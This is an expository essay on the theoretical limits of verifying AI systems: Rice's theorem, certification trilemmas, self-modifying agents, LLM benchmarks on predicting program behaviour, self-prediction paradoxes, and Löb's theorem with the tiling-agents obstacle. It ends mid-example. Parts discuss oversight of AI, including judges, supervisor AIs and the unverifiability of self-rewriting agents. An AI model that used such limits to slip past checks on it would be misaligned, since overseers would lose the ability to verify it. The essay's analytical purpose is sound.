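Rice's theorem is about behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything at all. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always halt with the correct answer to whether that program has the property.

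Take "never sends X", and say that an agent sends a message by halting with that message as its output. The property is behavioural. It is also non-trivial, since a program that always outputs "hello" has it and a program that always outputs X doesn't. Now suppose someone has written a checker, Guard, that decides this property for every program. Guard would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M and input w. The question is whether M halts on w.
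2. Write a new program N that ignores its own input, runs M on w, throws away the result, and then outputs X.
3. If M halts on w, N sends X on every input. If M runs forever on w, N never reaches its last line and never sends anything.
4. Give the text of N to Guard. The answer "never sends X" means that M runs forever on w, and the answer "sends X" means that it halts.

Writing N takes only a mechanical edit of M's text, and nobody has to run N. Since no program solves the halting problem, Guard can't exist.

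The proof needs only a small change to cover other properties. Let Loop be a program that never halts on any input, and let Q be a program chosen so that exactly one of Loop and Q has the property. This time N runs M on w and then runs Q on N's input. N behaves like Q if M halts on w and like Loop otherwise, so anyone who can tell whether N has the property can tell whether M halts on w.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result with a diagonal argument, in which an agent runs the checker on its own code and then acts to make the checker's answer wrong.

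### What the theorem leaves open

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that every truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its future behaviour, but the proof shows only that some autonomous agents can compute anything. It treats the agent's environment as an unlimited tape, and then chooses the agent's rules so that the agent simulates a universal machine. The trader provably never goes into debt, even though it arguably meets Azadi's definition of autonomy by keeping an internal state, letting that state affect its answers, and exchanging information with its surroundings.

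Rice's theorem applies to methods that must work for all programs. For one program and one yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is finding out which.

A fixed proof system won't always be enough to show whether a program ever sends X. Suppose a system proved only true claims and had a proof for every program that never sends X. Someone could then build Guard by searching through the system's proofs while also running the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Eventually, either the search would find a proof or the program would send X. Since Guard can't exist, any fixed system that proves only true claims must lack a proof for some programs that never send X. Adding axioms helps with particular programs, but the same argument applies to the larger system.

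The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which a checker can verify by counting them. A checker can also test properties of the text in place of behavioural ones. If a language has only one instruction for sending messages, a program without that instruction never sends X. A checker that approves only such programs will never approve one that sends X, but it will also reject every program that sends only harmless messages.

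Questions about a program's behavior can also become answerable when they include a time limit. A checker can find out whether a program sends X within a million steps on a given input by running it for that long. It can also settle the question for all inputs, because a program can read at most a million symbols of its input in that time, which leaves a finite number of cases (though far too many to try). Rice's theorem doesn't apply here because two programs with the same outputs may run at different speeds.

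Another way around Rice's theorem is to let the checker answer "don't know". A checker is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. The theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and certain to halt. A checker that never approves anything is sound, so a useful sound checker also has to approve many of the programs people want to run.

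The programmer can also supply a proof along with the program, an approach called proof-carrying code. The user then only has to check the proof, which is easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita points out that agents that must prove each action safe before taking it can't take a safe action if its proof is too long for the checker to accept.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to systems built around language models, with 22 types of certificate, including one for agents' actions. Another type concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. That certificate is sound, but its guarantee applies only under a condition that held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs and 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries.

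### Finite machines

As with halting, a larger computer can in principle answer any question about a finite machine's behaviour by going through the machine's possible states and inputs. Melo and colleagues note that checking the larger computer in the same way requires a still larger one, and so on. To limit the computation needed, they suggest that designers aim for about 2^80 cases to check, rather than the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a machine with a megabit of memory.

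The same applies to a language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover such a model, and that the obstacle is instead the amount of computation needed to analyse a large network.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once, tractable meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. A procedure can have any two of these properties. An exhaustive method can be sound and complete but may take exponential time. A method that certifies behaviour only over a limited range of inputs can be sound and tractable, and one that approves everything is complete and tractable.

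Part of the argument is that a fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, so an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same answers on all of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, and Agarwal concludes that no verifier can tell them apart without testing an input in that range. But a verifier that has the classifier's description can read the threshold directly, so this part of the argument holds only for verifiers that rely on tests.

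Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trilemma without counting tests. The first half of the derivation is about a single finite system. In the worst case, checking that system is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that some of those problems take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

The second half is about a guarantee that covers finite systems of every size. It uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Restricting the guarantee to finite systems doesn't help, as the message example shows. If a program ever sends X, it does so after finitely many steps, using finite memory. So "never sends X on any finite computer" means the same as "never sends X", which is undecidable.

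These results are standard mathematics, and the trilemma holds for a checker that has to handle every system and every specification. The argument depends on that requirement, which a developer can often drop. The developer needs a certificate for only one system, and can design that system to make the certificate easier to get. Gumbau Mezquita grants that no general theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will fail.

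### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that modify themselves. An update rule is a total program that takes an agent's text and returns the text of its next version. For certain update rules, no program can decide for every agent whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which is behavioural as long as the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and such a system is no longer general.

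An example in the same paper shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update rule produces a program that answers at most one input. The updated program is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict with certainty that the next one won't be. The question is undecidable only because it may be unclear whether the current version is safe.

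Whether the forecast is possible depends on the update rule. Suppose safety again means answering every input, and each new version must first run whatever program the old version named in its answer to input 0. An old version that answers every input with the same program's name is clearly safe, but the new version is safe only if that program halts, and no method can determine that in every case. An agent that installs arbitrary code is in roughly this position.

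Now suppose that each update makes the trader demand a slightly larger discount. Its behaviour keeps changing, but the line of code that compares the price with the budget stays, so it never goes into debt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to update rules limited to a few permitted changes, and thinks the limit sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

The paper also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to represent everything the first AI might do would itself be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor. This overlooks proof checkers. A short, fixed program can check a proof about a far more complicated program, no matter how capable or untrustworthy the proof's author is.

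### Building agents that are easy to check

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build AI systems from a finite set of components proved safe, combined only by operations proved to preserve safety, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems after they are built. Every system built this way is safe, and developers can build an unlimited number of different ones. The operations need proofs too, because two components that never send a password on their own could still send it together if each supplied half and an operation joined their outputs.

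Their other proposal is a filter that uses a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and either approves or rejects the output. The filter runs any model that is sure to halt, passes the output to the judge, and replaces a rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The combined system never produces anything the judge rejects, and proving this requires no analysis of the model.

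This argument depends on the judge. To check "never sends X", the judge only has to compare two strings, but to check "never helps anyone commit fraud", it would have to recognise fraud in any wording. In that case, the proof would guarantee only that the judge had approved each answer. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

They also want a guarantee that every agent halts. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may run forever, so they suggest a step counter that eventually forces it into a final state. They say guaranteed halting makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable, though they grant that it doesn't make a system aligned.

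"Never sends X" is undecidable even for programs that always halt. For any program M and input w, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and sends X if M has halted by then and "hello" otherwise. This program always halts, but it sends X for some n exactly when M halts on w, so deciding whether it ever sends X would solve the halting problem. In Melo and colleagues' worked example, the property is decidable because the network's input has a fixed length of L bits, so there are only 2^L inputs to try. A step counter also makes the property decidable if its limit doesn't grow with the input.

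Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite, halting machines can be certified only one at a time, whereas a general AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever it turns itself into. The objection is fair if the AI can rewrite itself without restriction, but a developer who builds only from proven parts wouldn't allow that. The two papers are largely compatible, since Gumbau Mezquita's is about arbitrary programs and Melo and colleagues' is about programs chosen because they are easy to verify. Neither paper shows whether anyone can build a highly capable AI within such restrictions. Melo and colleagues report no experiments and leave applying their method to language models to future work.

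### How well language models predict what code does

These theorems are about worst cases, and the code that people write is usually much easier. Researchers have therefore tested how much language models can work out from ordinary programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) used 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. The models saw the code and had to predict, without running anything, the final output for one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer run. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. In one case, the loop ran 1,002 times, and the models had to give the values of three variables after 501 rounds.

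| Model | Output, short run (%) | Output, long run (%) | Variables inside loop (%) | Variables after loop (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

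Most of this ability depends on letting the model reason before it answers. Models also did worse on longer runs of the same code. Of 2,397 pairs of Python answers, 528 were right only on the shorter run and 147 only on the longer one. The longer inputs also changed the arithmetic and the size of the answers, so length may not be the only cause. On one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others got none right. The test can't show whether a wrong answer came from bad arithmetic, a copying mistake or losing track of the program.

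The gap between models' accuracy on outputs and on variables suggests that a model can sometimes get the right output without following each step, perhaps by recognising a familiar algorithm. *CoRE* (2026), which tests models with roughly four questions per problem about what happens during a run, also found that models understood execution much less well than their output predictions suggested.

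In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the rules of a language or rely on habit. They gave open models the formal rules of a small C-like language and a program written in it. Each model had to say whether the program would run without an error, such as dividing by zero, and if not, which rule the program broke. In some tests, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction.

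With one of the two rule formats, the strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, got 99 per cent right on short programs written by people. Swapping the symbols reduced this to 77 per cent. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, it scored 89 per cent with normal symbols and 58 per cent with swapped ones. On the short programs, its most common mistake was to declare a faulty program valid, a mistake that a sound checker never makes.

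Termination is a harder question, because the answer has to hold for every input. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). About two thirds of the programs halt on every input. The scoring rewards caution, since a correct "halts" earns two points, "don't know" earns none, and a wrong "halts" loses 32. A correct "may run forever" earns one point, but only with a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow endlessly. A wrong "may run forever" loses 16 points.

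The researchers sampled ten answers per program and recorded "don't know" if the answers disagreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. This voting greatly helped weaker models, raising Qwen3-32B from 225 points to 2,895. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. PROTON won again in SV-COMP (2026).

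Scores fell as the programs got longer. GPT-5 made most of its errors on programs that run several threads at once, and almost none on ordinary loops and recursion. Renaming the functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence that the models hadn't just memorised the programs.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, its witness passed an automatic check only 41 per cent of the time. Most of the failed witnesses had the right format but described a run that the program couldn't make. The models did better on 40 short programs when they could instead state which inputs cause an endless run, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude's first attempt at this was exactly right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for witnesses on the same programs. Its score for stating the inputs fell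 to 77 per cent on 40 programs whose conditions involved squares or products, mainly because it left out a condition or found only some of the inputs.

A language model's judgment that a program halts isn't sound in the way a proof is, since even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Sultan and colleagues recommend pairing the models with symbolic proof checkers. If the user accepts only what the checker confirms, a wrong guess by the model wastes time but can't get a faulty program approved.

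## Can an agent predict its own decisions?

Predictions don't change what the C programs in those termination tests do, but they often change what an agent does if the agent learns of them. A diner who hears that she is about to order the fish may order the soup instead, and a trading program that reads a forecast of its own trades may trade differently. An agent that forecasts its own behaviour always knows the forecast, and knowing it can change what the agent does and make the forecast wrong.

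### A forecast given to a contrary device

Imagine a box with a red lamp and a green lamp. Someone enters a forecast of which lamp will light, and the box lights the other one. Its program is short:

```
def box(forecast):
    if forecast == "green":
        return "red"
    else:
        return "green"
```

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect that knew every force and position in nature at one moment could calculate the whole future. The paradox of predictability puts such an intellect in front of the box:

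1. The world is deterministic, so its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state.
2. A predictor inside this world knows the complete state and the laws, and never makes a mistake in calculating.
3. The predictor enters its forecast into the box before either lamp lights.
4. The box works as designed.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the forecast must be right, but 3 and 4 imply that it must be wrong, so the four can't all be true. Dorst therefore calls the paradox a demand for explanation rather than a real contradiction in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. Anyone can build the box, so most philosophers have looked for the fault in the predictor.

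### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics, a predicting machine can't foresee everything about its own future, because its description of itself would have to cover the act of describing, and its information about itself would always be slightly out of date. He also used Gödel's work on unprovable statements to argue that a machine can't always tell in advance whether it will be able to answer a question about its own consistency. This last argument fails for a machine that responds to all such questions with an error message, since it can easily predict that response.

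In 1960, the brain researcher Donald MacKay concluded that a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. His argument supposes that a scientist has a complete record of her brain, including what she will choose. If she comes to believe the record, her brain changes and the record is out of date. The scientist could write a record that would be accurate if she believed it, but it would be inaccurate if she didn't. However, a scientist who doesn't tell her the forecast can still predict her choice correctly. And although believing a forecast changes her brain, it may not change her choice. A hungry person who learns that she will eat lunch will probably still eat it.

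In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the predictor doesn't announce its forecast. The chooser has the same information and computing power as the predictor, so it works out the forecast itself and does the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this assumes both have enough time to finish, which is impossible. The same regress arises when two agents each try to simulate the other to the end. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that speed doesn't matter if the forecast is announced. The predictor can take as long as it likes, because the box doesn't calculate anything until it receives the forecast.

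### Which premise fails?

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 by distinguishing a predictor outside the world from one inside it. For a predictor inside the world, the world's starting state fixes both the forecast P and the lamp's state A. The forecast is correct only if P equals A, which nothing guarantees. With the box, A is always the opposite of P, so the forecast is always wrong. An outside observer's forecast isn't an event in the world, so the box can't react to it, and the observer can always predict the lamp correctly.

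This explains why the outsider succeeds, but an insider can also succeed if its forecast doesn't affect the outcome. An insider who knows that a colleague will enter "green" can write "red" on a slip of paper, keep it hidden, and be right. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) shows how an outsider can fail when giving the forecast interferes with the outcome. It describes a miniature universe of five dominoes, in which an outside demon has to indicate its forecast by placing a heavy block. To forecast that the last domino will fall, the demon must put the block where it props that domino up. To forecast that the domino will stand, the demon must put the block where it can't support the domino. The demon therefore can't give a correct forecast, even though it knows everything about this universe.

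Ismael's diagnosis begins with premise 2. The laws determine the future only given the total state of the world, and nobody inside the world can establish that they know the total state. However many past events a predictor has recorded, the laws also allow a world with those same events plus something else that arrives in time to change the result. In relativity, a place can always receive new influences that no earlier observer there could have detected.

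This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intellect could exist inside the world, but it doesn't explain the box. Someone who assumes that no stray comet is about to hit the table will be right about almost every ordinary device, and wrong about the box every time. Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations based on imprecise measurement, since an engineer can build a box that small errors don't affect. (Dorst's own solution is that laws of nature are summaries of the world's whole history, so that an insider can't know them all in advance if its future contains such a box. But nobody needs to know all the laws of nature to understand a five-line program.)

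The second half of Ismael's paper applies better to the box. Every route from the predictor's data to the lamp passes through the forecast, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction. Syrakos shows how a computer fails at this with the dominoes. If it simulates events in order, it gets stuck when it places the block, because that depends on a result it hasn't reached yet. If it guesses the result and corrects the guess, it alternates between "falls" and "stands" forever. It can't solve for all the moments at once either, because there is no solution.

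Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about halting, and Dorst agrees that the two have the same structure. But the box always halts after a couple of steps, and Syrakos notes that undecidability arises only with questions about whether something will ever happen. So although both use a diagonal argument, undecidability doesn't defeat the predictor. Turing's proof is closer to Scriven's version, in which the chooser has to compute the forecast before it can defy it.

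Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows nothing about whether deterministic systems are predictable. In his version of the box, a short program reads the user's prediction into one variable and puts the opposite value in another. The user can predict the program's behaviour perfectly for any input, but can't make the two variables equal. Calling one of them "prediction" makes this impossible task look like a failure to predict.

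He is right about determinism. Even if the predictor has to enter "green", it can work out that the red lamp will light. But his conclusion leaves out a practical limit. Someone who has to tell an agent what it will do can know everything about the agent and still be unable to announce a true prediction.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert proved limits that apply even when nobody has built a contrary box. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts with a set of possible histories of the world. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question it is considering and any data or program it holds, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both depend on the history. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup. The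 definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, because it doesn't depend on when anything happens.

No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is your conclusion no?", and both possible answers are wrong. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that the same question can be put in a way that doesn't seem to be about the device. The states the world could be in at 11 o'clock with the device answering yes will have become some set of states by noon. The device can be asked before 11 whether the world at noon will be outside that set.

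Two devices can't both infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose Alice has to say whether Bob will answer yes, while Bob has to say whether Alice will answer no. Alice is right only if their answers match, and Bob is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong. Two devices whose setups constrain each other can sometimes infer each other. Three devices can infer one another in a circle, each inferring the next, when any two of them can be set up independently, but not when all three can.

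Strong inference is Wolpert's closest counterpart to a universal interpreter. One device strongly infers another if, for any setup of the second device and either question about its conclusion, the first has a setup that puts the second into that setup and guarantees the right answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are independent. Strong inference is transitive, so if A and B strongly inferred each other, A would strongly infer itself. It would then infer its own conclusion, which no device can do.

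Wolpert's theorem is that there can be at most one universal device, meaning one that strongly infers every other device under consideration and infers every quantity under consideration. There may be none. In the 2007 abstract, Wolpert states this as a rule that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device". Taken literally, that is too broad, because A can strongly infer B while B strongly infers C.

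The proofs assume nothing about the laws of physics and don't rely on chaos or quantum randomness. They hold for a computer with unlimited speed or more power than any Turing machine, even if it is given the correct answer in advance. But they rule out only a guarantee of being right on every question, and don't establish how often a device must be wrong. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity, there could be a device that infers it, so the proofs don't prevent a computer from predicting every eclipse.

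An earlier version, Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, considers universes with at least two sufficiently capable computers. It concludes that nobody can build a computer that is guaranteed to process information faster than the universe does. The same proof applies to remembering the past, where the computer has unlimited time, so the limit is not just about speed.

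### Is deciding the fastest way to find out?

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that people feel free because they can't know what they will decide until they have finished deciding, even if the process is deterministic.

His argument concerns programs that answer yes or no within a limit of T steps, where silence counts as no. Lloyd adapts the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, in which a program runs a prediction method on itself and gives the opposite answer. A method that is always right must therefore take more than T steps on this program. By then the program has run out of time, and its silence has counted as a no. (The sketch ignores the few steps needed to reverse the answer.)

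Lloyd thus proves that any method able to predict every program must sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting. He doesn't prove this of most programs, or of any particular person. So the proof doesn't support his further claims that predicting people's decisions takes "on average" at least as much computation as making them, and that nobody can know their own decision without a process at least as involved. Consider a program that counts to a million and then answers no to every request. A reader can predict its answer in a few steps, and so could the program itself if its author added a line that printed the answer before the count. Lloyd also gives an example of a decision that was easier to predict than to make. He used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, while his wife knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

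Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, goes further and holds that a physical agent cannot predict its own future states at all. Syrakos argues for a similar view on grounds of memory, since a computer would have to store all its future memory contents in the memory it has now. As with the self-records discussed earlier, this is a serious obstacle to predicting a machine's complete state. It is much less of an obstacle to predicting one decision, which may take a single bit and, as with the five-line trader and the yacht, no simulation. (Whether language models have useful knowledge of this kind is a question for experiments.)

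An agent can also know what it will do by deciding in advance. Ismael imagines asking a predictor what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays will be correct, so it is free to choose. Similarly, an agent that reliably does what it says it will do can forecast "I will refuse" and be right. The agent makes the decision by forecasting it, rather than discovering a decision it had already made.

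### When an announced forecast can be right

An agent that hears a yes-or-no forecast about one of its actions can react in four ways: act regardless, refrain regardless, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only doing the opposite makes every forecast wrong. If the agent does what the forecast says, either forecast would be right, so the forecaster chooses the outcome. Most people are less consistent than an agent that follows one of these rules, and might go along with a forecast unless they suspected someone was using it to manipulate them.

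Forecasts in the form of probabilities give the forecaster more room. Suppose a trading agent buys less often the more strongly others expect it to buy. If it hears a forecast p, it buys with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecaster who ignores this reaction might announce 0.9, which would be correct if the agent had heard a forecast of zero. But on hearing 0.9, the agent buys with probability 0.36. The forecaster can keep replacing the forecast with the latest result:

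| Announced forecast | Resulting probability of buying |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.684 |
| 0.684 | 0.4896 |
| 0.4896 | 0.606 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The results converge on the forecast in the last row, which the forecaster can also find directly. A self-consistent forecast must satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. If the forecaster announces this number, the agent reacts to it and buys with exactly that probability, but no one can tell from the forecast whether the agent will buy this time.

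Two papers from 1954 showed that this works for a wide range of reactions. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered public forecasts of economic events such as prices. Both papers assumed that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the result. The proof is short when the forecast is a single probability. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so if it changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast at some point.

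The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it, which requires knowing how the agent reacts to forecasts. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produces doesn't always work. For example, if an agent acts with probability 1 − p when the forecast is p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. There may also be several self-consistent forecasts, in which case the forecaster's choice of which to publish affects how likely the agent is to act.

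If the agent's reaction to the forecast jumps, there may be no self-consistent forecast. For example, an agent might act whenever p, the forecast probability that it will act, is below 0.5, and not otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the agent act, so the forecast should have been 1. Any forecast of 0.5 or more stops it from acting, so the forecast should have been 0. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 0.5, then 0.5 is correct. Reflective oracles, which are idealised devices for answering questions about programs that can consult them, use randomness in a similar way.

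## Can a reasoner trust the proofs of a copy of itself?

An agent can trust its future self without predicting exactly what that self will do. Someone driving to a new city plans a route but not every turn of the wheel, because she trusts herself to handle the details on the way. Demski and Garrabrant, who use a similar example, call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. No consistent proof system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that acts only on proofs in such a system can't get this trust by proving that its own proofs are reliable.

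### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

For a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, □P means "the system can prove P". Every proof is a finite text that a number can encode, so □P is a claim about numbers that the system can use in its own proofs. Levine distinguishes this claim from an outsider's observation that the system proves P.

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it can handle basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The theorem is no reason to doubt Peano Arithmetic, which stronger systems prove consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would give little reason to trust it anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

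Martin Löb's 1955 theorem is more general. If a system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), it also proves P. For example, Peano Arithmetic can't prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", because it would then also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

Gödel's theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

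### How the proof of Löb's theorem works

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **Fact A.** If the system proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check a finished proof.
- **Fact B.** The system proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). In words, a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P can be joined into a proof of Q.
- **Fact C.** The system proves □P → □□P. In words, if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. This is Fact A, stated inside the system.

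It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians build such sentences with the same method that Kleene's recursion theorem uses to give a program its own text.

Now assume that the system proves □P → P. It can then prove each of these lines:

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | If L is true, then if L is provable, P is true. | How L was built |
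| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 1 is provable. | Fact A |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, P is true". | Line 2, Fact B |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | If L is provable, then if that is itself provable, P is provable. | Line 3, Fact B |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. | Fact C |
| 6 | □L → □P | If L is provable, P is provable. | Lines 4 and 5 |
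| 7 | □L → P | If L is provable, P is true. | Line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | L | L is true. | Line 7 is equivalent to L |
| 9 | □L | L is provable. | Line 8, Fact A |
| 10 | P | P is true. | Lines 7 and 9 |

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to go from "P is provable" to "P is true". The rest of the proof holds for any P, true or false.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if agents with that design are willing to hand over to successors with the same design, as identical tiles cover a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents take an action only after finding a proof that it will achieve the goal, according to Fallenstein's summary in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*.

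Imagine a trader of this kind. It buys something only after proving in Peano Arithmetic that the purchase is safe, meaning that it won't lead to debt. Its owner offers to replace it with a faster trader that uses the same rule and the same proof system, and that will deal with contracts the old trader has never seen. The old trader will agree only if it can prove that the new one's purchases will all be safe. It reasons as follows:

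1. The new trader's code allows a purchase b only if Peano Arithmetic proves "b is safe". The old trader can prove this by reading the code.
2. To conclude that b really is safe, the old trader needs the implication "if 'b is safe' is provable, then b is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves that implication only if it already proves that b is safe.
4. The old trader needs the implication for every purchase the new one might consider. It would have to prove them all safe, including the ones that aren't.

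So the old trader can't approve its replacement, even though the two reason identically. Grigoryan (2026) writes in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* that the agent would have to prove directly what it wanted to delegate.

The obstacle arises only when a successor's safety depends on the truth of proofs it hasn't found yet. The old trader could easily approve the five-line trader, which compares the price with the budget. Suppose someone replaced that comparison with an unlimited search for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the price is within the budget. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the new version would never overspend either, but Peano Arithmetic couldn't prove that it never would.

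If the proofs are limited in length, the old trader could in principle go through every possible proof and confirm its conclusion. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 texts of 1,000 symbols. Löb's theorem is still a problem for a shorter general argument, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives a version of it for reasoners with limited memory and time. Levine lists the open problem of how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of "if P is provable, then P is true". Until someone solves it, it is hard to say how high the limit on proof length has to be before the bounded theorem matters.

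Another solution is to have the agent prove a weaker claim. In the 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result*, the agent proves that safety proofs will exist, rather than proving safety itself. The old trader can prove this because step 1 already shows that every purchase by the new trader will come with a proof. Copies can then approve copies indefinitely. The post warns that the method will be brittle. Someone outside the system must also still infer "safe" from "provably safe", which is a small step for an engineer who already trusts Peano Arithmetic.

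### A chain of weaker systems

An agent can trust the proofs of a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let S0 be Peano Arithmetic, and let S1 be S0 with an extra axiom for every sentence P, "if S0 proves P, then P is true". S2 adds the same axioms about S1, and so on. An agent that uses S3 can approve a successor that uses S2, because the implication it needs at step 2 is an axiom of S3. That successor can approve one that uses S1, which can approve one that uses S0.

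The agent that uses S0 can't approve another like itself, so the chain stops there unless the next agent uses a theory weaker than Peano Arithmetic. Starting at S1000 would allow a thousand handovers, but the designer has to choose the number in advance. Each successor also starts with fewer axioms than the agent that built it, even though it is supposed to be more capable. For example, the S3 agent can prove that S2 is consistent, but its successor, which uses S2, can't.

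An agent that takes its successors' reliability for granted has a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. Today it can press the button or leave it for tomorrow. It trusts tomorrow's version of itself to do only things that lead to a press, so it concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. The reasoning on each day is consistent, but its conclusion that someone will press the button is false.

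### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent astray about a choice it is making now. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's source code. In outline:

```
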